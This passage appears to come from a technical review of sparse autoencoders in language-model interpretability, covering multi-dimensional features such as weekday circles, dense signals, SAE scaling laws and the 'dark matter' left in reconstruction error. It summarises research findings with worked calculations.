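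Lindsey and colleagues found that the model reuses its intermediate latents for addition in other contexts. The latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the next time should end in 5. It is also active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, where the publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced this latent with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A short description of the latent would cover all these cases, but how the model finds the numbers to add has to be worked out separately for each context, which they did not do.

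The full list of heuristics is long. Nikankin and colleagues needed 3,200 neurons for addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 300. That is far fewer than the 90,601 entries in a table of answers, but many more than the steps in the school method. In a smaller Anthropic model, 2,931 transcoder latents were prominent on sums of two numbers below 100. The circuit for sums of three numbers has only ten parts because a whole MLP, with thousands of neurons, is counted as one part.

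Measures of sparsity and reconstruction error would not detect that many of the rules come from positions on a few circles. A latent for additions where one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 fires on about 2% of two-digit additions, and additions are rare in ordinary text, so it will never count as dense. A dictionary could also reconstruct the activations well and give every latent a clear label, yet readers could not tell from the labels that the rules share this structure. The helix describes the structure compactly, but it does not explain part of each neuron's behaviour or the rotation itself.

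The list also doesn't predict the model's mistakes well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong matched more rules on average, but the matching neurons together promoted the right answer slightly less strongly. To predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, a person would have to add up the contributions of all those neurons, which is close to running the model.

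## When can a signal that is always present be taken apart?

An always-present variable has a value on every token, few dimensions, and a meaning that a person can name. One example is a token's position in the text, which is a single number. In a non-decomposable computation, many dimensions vary on every token and the effect of each depends on the others, so the parts can't be understood separately. Both can appear in a sparse dictionary as unexplained latents or as reconstruction error.

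Three tests help to tell them apart:

| Test | Always-present variable | Non-decomposable computation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove directions from the signal one at a time | A few directions carry almost all of the effect | The loss keeps rising with each direction |
| Retrain the dictionary from another seed | The same small subspace returns, even if its latents change | No small subspace returns |
| Change one part at several settings of the others | The effect is predictable and the same each time | The effect depends on the other parts in every basis tried |

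Position, confidence and the labels that bind attributes to entities each do well on at least one of these tests.

The third test has a simple formula. Let $f(a, b)$ be some output of the model when two parts of a signal have the values $a$ and $b$. If a researcher changes them to $a'$ and $b'$, the interaction between the parts is

$$I = f(a', b') - f(a', b) - f(a, b') + f(a, b).$$

If the parts act separately, $I$ is zero whatever values they take. A large interaction is not conclusive, because it may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong parts. A successful intervention can also mislead, because patching a subspace may produce the intended effect through a normally dormant pathway, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) demonstrates.

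### Why the data may favour no set of parts

Suppose that a model stores $k$ always-present variables along perpendicular directions, and that their values are independent Gaussians with equal variance $\sigma^2$. The probability density of the values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_k)$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{k/2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If the coordinates of $x$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the density of $x$ depends only on its length. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the length, so the new coordinates are also independent Gaussians with variance $\sigma^2$. We therefore can't determine which axes the model uses from a sample of activations, however large.

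Learning rotated axes could hide a variable that is easy to name. Suppose there are six such variables, one of which is position, and an SAE learns six antipodal pairs of latents along rotated axes that are all equally correlated with position. Each axis then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$ with position, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.39. Sun and colleagues' test for position latents requires 0.4, so all the latents would fail it, even though a linear probe on the six axes would recover position exactly.

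Sparsity makes the problem worse when there are many variables. With 100 of them, a TopK dictionary that can spend ten latents on the signal keeps the ten largest coordinates. For a Gaussian, the largest 10% of values are those more than 1.645 standard deviations from zero, and their share of the variance is

$$2\left[\,1.645\,\phi(1.645) + 0.05\,\right] \approx 0.34 + 0.10 = 0.44,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The dictionary loses the other 56%, and it does equally badly with any rotation of the axes. If the signal instead had only ten nonzero coordinates on each token, the dictionary would keep all of it with the right axes and about 44% with randomly rotated ones. In that case, the data strongly favour one set of parts.

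Counting dense latents would not reveal the Gaussian signal. The dictionary needs 200 latents to cover the positive and negative directions of 100 axes. With ten active at a time, each fires on only 5% of tokens, which is below the usual threshold for a dense latent.

A larger dictionary can do better than 44% by adding directions between the axes, but progress is slow. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a feature that occupies $d$ dimensions and has length $t$. If at most $k < d$ latents can be active and the error may not exceed $\varepsilon$, they prove that the number of directions needed is at least

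$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, provided that the feature's values fill some patch of the sphere of radius $t$. With 100 dimensions and ten active latents, the exponent is 9, so halving the permitted error multiplies this minimum by 512. With 100 active latents, 100 directions would be enough for a perfect reconstruction (200 if strengths can't be negative).

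### What could break the tie

Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and their variance differs between directions. Unequal variances single out the principal components, but the model may not use these axes. A non-Gaussian shape can also single out axes, and sparsity may then select the wrong ones. For example, suppose two independent variables each take the value $+1$ or $-1$. Along the true axes, every token needs two active latents. Along axes rotated by 45 degrees, every token has one coordinate at $\pm 1.41$ and the other at 0, so one latent is enough. An SAE would therefore learn four latents for the four combinations of values and none for either variable.

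*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Apollo Research, 2025) makes a more general version of this argument. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain how the activations are distributed, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. It argues that decomposing one activation space at a time is likely to find features of the activations.

The later layers can settle a question that the activations leave open. If the next layer reads only the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, then $w$ is the direction that matters, even if $x$ is perfectly Gaussian. Products can also have preferred axes. If a later layer computes $x_1 x_2$, the effect of changing $x_1$ depends on $x_2$, which looks like an interaction that can't be split. But

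$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

so the interaction disappears if the parts are the sum and the difference. The same is possible for any function made up only of squares and products of pairs. It is generally not possible with products of three. In ten variables, such a function has 220 free coefficients, while choosing ten perpendicular axes and a strength for each gives only 55 free numbers. Most of these functions therefore have interactions in every set of perpendicular axes. One can still write them as sums of cubes along a larger set of overlapping directions, but every term would normally be active on every token.

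Different parts of the later layers may also read the same subspace along different axes, in which case no single set of axes is correct.

### The circle of weekdays

Sometimes the natural part has more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when this is so. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that satisfy one of two conditions:

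- **Separable:** $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, so that $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of a place are an approximate example.
- **Mixture:** the feature is made up of cases that never occur together, and at least one of them needs fewer dimensions. An example is a set of dog breeds with a direction for each breed.

A circle meets neither condition, because knowing one coordinate of a point leaves only two possible values for the other. A Gaussian is separable, since some rotation always makes its coordinates independent. If its variance is the same in every direction, every rotation does this, so a feature can be reducible without having a unique set of parts.

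To find irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. They scored each group by how independent the coordinates of its reconstructions could be made and how many of the points fell close to a line. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the one for weekdays ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. In each of these three groups, the reconstructed activations lay around a circle in calendar order.

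They then tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 month questions, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers moved the day or month token's activation to a different point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day or month. In Mistral, the angle on the circle largely determined the answer.

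This is good evidence that the plane holds what the models need for the task, but not that they calculate by moving around the circle. GPT-2 has the same circles but gets almost all of these questions wrong. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also cites a recent finding that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute.

Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them, and they note that their definitions are purely statistical.

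### A ring or seven points?

A circle is irreducible if its points are spread all the way round. Engels and colleagues saw that the days of the week sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, but they found a hint of continuity in Mistral. Adding "very early" before a day moved its activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues tested for continuity more thoroughly, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the ring behaves like seven separate states.

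They first moved a weekday's activation around the ring at layer 2 and measured how the model's output and layer 28 changed. Both changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between. Moving the activation at layer 28 changed the output smoothly, because the scores follow the activation fairly directly that close to the output. This may explain why earlier work had found smooth steering.

They then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps:

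- **Time of day:** In sentences such as "It was 3 am on Monday", the hour moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases that had nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.
- **Uncertainty:** Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" did not produce points between the two days. As the sentence became less certain, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke, and at an even split its distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller.
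- **Natural text:** In about 33,000 web excerpts, the points for a given weekday were widely scattered. But most of the scatter came from the context shifting all seven days together. When the researchers removed this shift, seven clear clusters remained.

The model represents the hour and the day separately, so the two can be taken apart, though a person might expect them to share one continuous ring. In a steering experiment, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along the direction that separates late from early, which lies outside the weekday ring, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later, or 1.8 hours earlier when reversed. The main direction for clock time in the activations was almost perpendicular to the weekday plane, at 88°.

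The step-like response is weaker evidence for seven states than the empty gaps are. Part of the response came from the scores of the weekday tokens, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons for such plateaus are poorly understood. Weekdays are also discrete in ordinary language, so the result may not carry over to continuous concepts such as colour.

If the seven-state account is right, an SAE could represent the weekday with seven latents, only one active at a time. That description would be sparse, but it would leave out the days' circular arrangement.

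### How SAEs divide a curved feature

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs represent curved features, which they call manifolds. They distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the feature's subspace and fires together on every point. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the feature, and few fire together. In dilution, many overlapping latents fire at once, and no small group accounts for the whole feature.

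In the first experiment, TopK SAEs were trained on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. As the number of active latents rose, the SAEs went from shattering to capture and then to dilution. Capture was best when about four latents were active.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they picked the latents that explained it best and counted how many it took. The variance explained kept rising as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so the SAEs were in the dilution regime. On the manifold of calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some latents that fire on years with a particular last digit and others that fire on a particular decade. Together these latents preserve the curve, but nobody could recognise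 it from a single latent.

Another reason latents change between training runs is that a curve has many equally good tilings, so two SAEs can reconstruct it equally well with different latents.

Bhalla and colleagues also argue that similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues used to group latents, is a poor guide to which latents belong together. Latents that span a plane can have nearly perpendicular directions, and latents at opposite ends of a curve can have dissimilar ones. They instead fitted an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other after accounting for the other latents. On Llama's latents, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a group for measurement uncertainty in scientific text that they had not been looking for. They call this method an unreliable workaround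 because latents that respond to several things make the statistics less clear.

### Does sparsity hide reasoning?

Weekdays and years take few dimensions. Reasoning might take many, because a model can express the same argument in countless ways. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparse training would then keep superficial signs of reasoning and lose the rest. They model an activation on reasoning text as

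$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is Gaussian noise spread evenly over $k-1$ other perpendicular directions, with an expected squared length of 1. They give the SAE a perfect dictionary, so that any loss comes from the sparsity penalty.

With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best strengths are the true coordinates moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and any coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ in magnitude becomes zero. Suppose $a = b = 1$, so that the cue and the varying part $g$ start out equally strong, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its squared length. If $g$ is spread over four directions, it keeps about 42%. If it is spread over 100, a typical coordinate is only 0.1, and $g$ keeps about 0.24%.

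Ma and colleagues prove that the retained share falls exponentially with the number of dimensions when $\lambda$ and $b$ are fixed. They also prove a weaker bound for TopK. With ten active latents and 100 dimensions, this bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative, while direct calculation gives 44%. With 2,000 dimensions, the bound is about 9%.

The argument assumes that the varying part of reasoning is a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, so no set of axes is better than another. It explains what a sparse dictionary would do to such a signal, but it gives no evidence that reasoning has this form. If each style of reasoning had its own rarely active direction, the same dictionary could keep those directions.

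Ma and colleagues tested latents that other researchers had treated as signs of reasoning. Researchers usually find such latents by comparing worked reasoning with ordinary text. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents that differed most between the two. To check whether a few words could trigger each latent, they inserted the words or short phrases that most strongly activated it into non-reasoning text. They tried several ways of inserting them and classified the latent by the strongest effect. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded at least weakly.

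The range depends on a generous threshold. A latent counts as weakly driven by words if its average activation rises by 0.2 standard deviations, and taking the strongest of several attempts makes that threshold easier to reach. In the main results, which cover two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 23% to 66% of latents showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations, so many still seem to detect phrases.

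They gave 248 of the remaining latents to Gemini 3 Pro, which tried up to ten times to find counterexamples for each one. It wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate the latent, and paraphrased reasoning text to try to stop it from firing. The procedure classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard was strict, since a genuine feature had to fire on reasoning rather than on its typical phrases, and keep firing when the reasoning was paraphrased. A determined search might also find counterexamples for latents that represent simpler concepts, so this result doesn't show how much worse reasoning latents are than others.

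In the last experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its three top-ranked latents, at twice their maximum activation. The model's score on competition mathematics problems fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% with two of the latents and did not change with the third. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but the fall to 13.6% is large. Steering this strongly might damage the model whatever direction is used, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the latents represent.

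The experiments show that a latent which separates reasoning from other text often detects how reasoning is worded, but not what happened to the rest of the signal. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, their tests examine one latent at a time, and information about reasoning may be spread across many. Testing whether this information is dense would require looking for a subspace that predicts how the model reasons, checking whether it recurs across seeds, and measuring how many dimensions it needs.

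### Is the hypothesis wrong, or only the unit?

These cases matter for the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features correspond to directions. Chris Olah, writing for Anthropic in July 2024, argued that the usual statement of the hypothesis combines two separate claims. One is that each feature has a single dimension, and the other is that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and become more intense by scaling. He considers linearity more important. Most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions, but if features don't add and scale, researchers would have to revisit even basic questions, such as how to think about a model's weights.

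On this view, a circle of weekdays is linear if distance from the centre measures intensity and the angle represents the meaning. The evidence roughly fits. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as closer to cones, with a separate direction for intensity, and Gupta and colleagues found that uncertainty moves a weekday towards the centre while keeping its angle the same.

Olah also asks when a multi-dimensional feature is more than a collection of one-dimensional ones. He suggests that continuity would be evidence for this, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues' results count against it for weekdays. The question is still open for quantities that vary continuously, such as colour or the numbers in an addition problem.

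Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, is more sceptical in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He separates a weak claim, that models represent many features as directions, from a strong claim, that they represent essentially all features this way. Smith thinks the weak claim now has considerable support, but that finding more linear features does little to establish the strong one, because a method that can only find directions can't show whether the model also contains something else.

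In the discussion below the post, Smith said a mechanism that is hard to describe in terms of features would be evidence against the strong claim. He uses "feature" to mean a direction with a specific function in the model. He gave the work of Engels and colleagues as an example of evidence against one-dimensional features. He also warned that one can always rescue the hypothesis by making the definition of a feature vaguer.

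One can change the unit of decomposition and test whether the description becomes sparse again. Dalili and Mahdavi did this by replacing each latent's single direction with a small learned subspace. Only a few subspaces can be active on a token, but each can use all of its dimensions. In Mistral-7B, they selected the units that respond to month names, which were 77 latents in a standard SAE and eight subspaces in theirs. Two of the subspaces contributed 67% of the selected units' total activation, while the 12 main latents contributed 28%. One subspace contained all twelve months in order around a ring.

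In GPT-2, their method also reduced absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some cases that a general latent should cover, but it reconstructed activations less well than a standard SAE with the same budget. A better unit can therefore make some features easier to interpret without explaining more of the activations. Dictionaries with an explicit dense part instead set aside capacity for content that is present on every token.

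Changing the unit is not an adequate defense of the strong hypothesis if the unit can be any size. A single 100-dimensional subspace would describe the Gaussian signal perfectly with one active unit, but an interpreter would still have to explain 100 numbers on every token.

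## Does the residue stop shrinking as dictionaries grow?

When researchers enlarge a dictionary but keep the number of active latents fixed, the error falls more and more slowly, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. A signal that fills many dimensions and has no preferred axes would produce this pattern, because a sparse dictionary can hardly represent it. But features too rare for any dictionary to have learned, or weaknesses in the SAEs, could produce nearly the same pattern.

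### OpenAI's scaling law

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of different sizes on GPT-4's activations until the error stopped improving. They fitted the results with

$$y = \alpha x^{\beta} + e,$$

where $x$ is the number of latents, $\beta$ is negative, and $e$ is a constant that they call the irreducible loss. Without $e$, every doubling of the dictionary would remove the same percentage of the error. Including it substantially improved the fit. They then fitted the error as a function of both the number of latents $n$ and the number active on each token $k$:

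$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k}\; n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} \;+\; e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}.$$

This error is scaled the same way as FVU. The first term shrinks by about 11% each time the dictionary doubles in size at $k=32$, and by about 14% at $k=128$. The other term doesn't depend on $n$. The table shows values calculated from the formula.

| Active latents $k$ | Latents $n$ | Shrinking term | Constant term | Total error |
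|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 32 | 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 128 | 131,072 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 128 | 16.8 million | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |

At 16.8 million latents, about the size of Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, the constant makes up two thirds of the error at $k=32$ and three quarters at $k=128$. Quadrupling $k$ lowers the constant by only 11%. The formula applies only when $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions. Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

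Gao and colleagues did not at first expect a constant. They suggest that activations may contain structure besides sparse features. In the extreme case of unstructured noise, they expect the error to fall with an exponent close to zero. Dalili and Mahdavi proved a lower bound that shows how small such an exponent can be. For a feature that fills 1,000 dimensions, with ten active latents, the bound on the worst-case squared error falls only as $n^{-0.02}$, or about 1.4% each time the dictionary doubles in size. Over any range of sizes that researchers can test, this would look like a constant.

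### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) took this suggestion to mean that activations have components denser than ordinary features. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, they studied the error vectors directly, splitting the error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a part that it can't.

Suppose an activation is $3u + 2v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit directions, and the dictionary has a latent for $u$ but none for $v$. The error is $2v$. A fixed matrix that picks out the $v$ part predicts this error exactly on every token. Now suppose the dictionary also has a latent for $v$, but it fires only above a threshold of 1. The error is then zero for any activation that contains $2v$ and $0.8v$ for any that contains $0.8v$. No fixed matrix can reproduce both results.

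In general, with $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$ for the error, the two parts are

$$e_{\text{lin}}(x) = Bx, \qquad e_{\text{non}}(x) = e(x) - Bx,$$

where $B$ is the matrix that best predicts $e(x)$ from $x$ (plus a bias). The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activations' variance that $\hat{x} + Bx$ still misses. Engels and colleagues used publicly available SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others.

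The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, and less for larger dictionaries and higher L0. The map does more than undo shrinkage, which makes Gemma Scope reconstructions about 10% too short. If it only corrected their length, its output would point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

The squared length of the error was easier to predict. A linear regression on the activation explained 70–95% of its variance, although it did worse in the first few and last few layers. One would expect this if the error were mostly a sum of nearly perpendicular features that the dictionary lacks. If a feature is either absent or present with strength $s$, it contributes $s^2$ to the squared length when present, and the dot product of the activation with $s$ times the feature's direction is also $s^2$.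 Summing these dot products over the missing features gives the total.

Large and small dictionaries also reconstruct the same tokens poorly. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well.

In the middle layers (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0. Engels and colleagues assumed that this would continue, so they fitted a horizontal line to the nonlinear error at layer 20 and a power law plus a constant to the total error. The fitted total levelled off above the line, which implies that some linear error would remain even in a very large dictionary.

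At layers 5 and 19 of the smaller model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one, the nonlinear FVU did fall somewhat as the dictionary grew, although the few SAEs available at those layers make this uncertain. A higher L0 also lowered it.

### What the two parts contain

Engels and colleagues interpret the split by writing the error as a sum of three things:

$$e(x) = \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x) + \sum_{i>m} w_i\, y_i.$$

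$\text{Dense}(x)$ is everything in the activation that is not a sparse sum of features. $\text{Introduced}(x)$ is the error the SAE makes on the $m$ features it has learned. The last sum covers the features the SAE hasn't learned. A linear map can recover dense content and missing features if they lie in a subspace separate from the learned features. It probably can't recover the introduced error, because the SAE's encoder is nonlinear.

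On this reading, dense structure is mostly in the linear error. The horizontal line mainly measures the SAE's own mistakes, and the dense part is the gap between that line and the level where the total error settles.

To test this, Engels and colleagues used one SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations, so they knew every feature. They hid some latents to imitate missing features, then added Gaussian noise to the activations to imitate dense content, or to the reconstructions to imitate the SAE's mistakes. The estimated dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activations, and the estimated mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the reconstructions. Each estimate correlated only weakly with the other noise (0.10 and 0.14).

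The method failed on activations built from 100,000 random directions. It detected nonlinear error even with no noise added, and the amount depended on how many features were hidden. The interpretation therefore depends on real features being arranged similarly to an SAE's latents.

Other experiments support the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. Its squared length was harder to predict from the activation. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part had an FVU of about 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the linear part, and its latents scored about five points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are small, and both SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained.

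### Better encoders and more active latents

If the nonlinear error consists of the SAE's mistakes, a better encoder might reduce it. An SAE's encoder calculates the strengths of all its latents in a single step, which is fast but may select the wrong latents. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries of the layer 20 SAEs and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that builds each reconstruction greedily. With the same number of active latents, this cut the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so the encoder is probably not the main source of this error. The test isn't decisive, because a greedy search can miss the best combination of latents and training had adapted the dictionary to the original encoder.

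In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) changed the activation function instead. Their function is a ratio of two polynomials whose coefficients the SAE learns, with negative outputs set to zero. All the latents share it, so it adds only 20 numbers. They fine-tuned existing SAEs for three small models, keeping L0 almost the same.

The function helped ReLU SAEs far more than newer designs. On Gemma 2 2B, it cut reconstruction error by 69% for a ReLU SAE, but by only 4.9% for a TopK SAE and 0.9% for a JumpReLU SAE. A control on Pythia-160m suggests that the gain for ReLU SAEs doesn't come only from extra training. Fine-tuning with the new function held fixed lowered a ReLU SAE's error from 2.60 to 2.54, while learning the function as well lowered it to 1.69. ReLU SAEs probably gain the most because a learned function can correct their shrinkage, which the newer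 designs already mostly avoid. Yin and colleagues tested dictionaries of at most 65,536 latents, so their results don't show whether the error levels off in larger ones.

Allowing more active latents lowers reconstruction error, but explained variance may be a poor guide to how much this helps the model. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on the Qwen3 models. Despite the title, the dictionaries they compare have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. Doubling L0 from 80 to 160 had a limited effect on explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions when it ran on the reconstructions.

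Their larger dictionaries were also less reliable for attention outputs. At one early layer, the 65,000-latent SAE explained an unusually low share of the variance at both settings of L0. He and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionary splits features into fragments and is harder to optimise. Part of an apparent floor could therefore come from imperfect optimisation of large SAEs.

### Features too rare to learn

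In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Chris Olah suggested that much of what dictionaries miss may be extremely rare features. A dictionary with 13 million features for a Claude model had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. The model also has information about individual coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places. Olah concluded that there may be at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found. He compared the missing features to dark matter, and warned that features below some frequency may be impossible to find without much more efficient methods.

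If a model has many rare features, the error can seem to stop shrinking when it is still falling slowly. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature occurs on a share of tokens proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, and a dictionary with $N$ latents learns the $N$ most common features. The features it misses contribute an error proportional to $N^{-a}$. If $a$ is 0.05, halving this error takes about a million times as many latents. A single power law is a straight line on a log-log plot, so it wouldn't explain why Gao and colleagues needed a constant. But if common features follow a steeper law than rare ones, the error will fall quickly at first and then very slowly.

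Michaud, Gorton and McGrath pointed out that a dictionary may not learn features in order of frequency. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), they treat training as a problem of allocating latents. If feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of tokens and receives $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

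An SAE needs only one latent for a feature that is either present or absent, but it can keep using more latents for a manifold by splitting it into smaller stretches. In toy experiments with a ReLU SAE and an L1 penalty, the loss kept falling until the SAE used dozens of latents for a circle.

Suppose a manifold occurs on 1% of tokens and its loss falls as $n^{-0.05}$. The thousandth latent on the manifold lowers the total loss by about $0.01 \times 0.05 \times 1000^{-1.05} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, a latent for a new feature lowers the loss by less than this if the feature occurs less than once in about three million tokens. The SAE would therefore add a thousandth latent to the manifold before learning a feature that rare, such as the name of a small café.

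If every feature is a manifold whose loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary when $\beta > a$. When $\beta < a$, the share of latents that find a new feature tends towards zero. In a simulation with a single very common manifold and $a = 0.5$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only three million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real SAEs behave this way, since nobody knows the true frequencies or the shapes of real manifolds. Their model also assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. More encouragingly, they found that when the points on a toy manifold varied in length as well as direction, the SAEs did not divide it into ever smaller pieces, and the loss soon stopped falling. The weekday circles are somewhat like this, since the points' distance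 from the centre varies with the degree of certainty.

### A dictionary for one subject

Training on a narrower range of text makes some rare features common. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 to about a million latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs at every L0. They had latents for specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis, while many of the medical latents in a Gemma Scope SAE were for common words such as "often" and "used".

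O'Neill and colleagues split the error of the medical SAEs into linear and nonlinear parts. The total error was smaller than Gemma Scope's, and a linear map could predict less of it. This supports the idea that missing features make up much of the linear error in general-purpose dictionaries. The nonlinear FVU was higher than Gemma Scope's, so the reduction in total error came entirely from the linear part.

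Medical concepts probably don't account for all of the improvement. One collection of entrance exam questions supplied 183,000 of the 195,000 examples, and O'Neill and colleagues put every example into the same format. An SAE trained on this data can learn the format and the style of the questions, which Gemma Scope SAEs would have gained much less from learning.

The study also can't show whether the error would level off in a specialised dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues raised the target L0 from 20 to about 650 as they enlarged the dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, so the effect of dictionary size is hard to separate from the effect of L0.

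### Are the errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors seemed to matter more than their size suggests, whereas errors that the model ignores would matter less. According to Engels and colleagues, he found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions raised the next-token loss more than adding random errors of the same length did. He called the SAE errors pathological.

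Later work by Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Daniel Lee compared SAE errors with changes along the difference between two real activations, instead of changes in a random direction. SAE errors then no longer looked unusually harmful. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions overlaps little with the few directions along which activations vary most. If later layers depend mostly on those few directions, a random change will do little damage. The difference between two activations is the kind of change that the model normally encounters and responds to.

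The later work suggests that SAE errors aren't especially damaging, but it gives no reason to ignore the residue. Gurnee's result counts against the simplest noise explanation, because noise spread evenly over all directions should do no more damage than his random errors. Either the residue includes things the model uses, or the SAE's errors lie along directions that affect the model's computation.

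Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored roughly as much as its size predicted, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. Leaving out the nonlinear part therefore hurts performance, even if that part contains few new features.

### Does explained variance mean explanation?

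Scaling studies usually treat a smaller residue as a sign of a better explanation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on artificial and real activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

The artificial activations had 100 dimensions, and each was a sum of about 20 features drawn from a set of 3,200. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. In the more realistic setting, where some features were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU and the other two designs recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. In a simpler setting where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none but explained about 67% of the variance.

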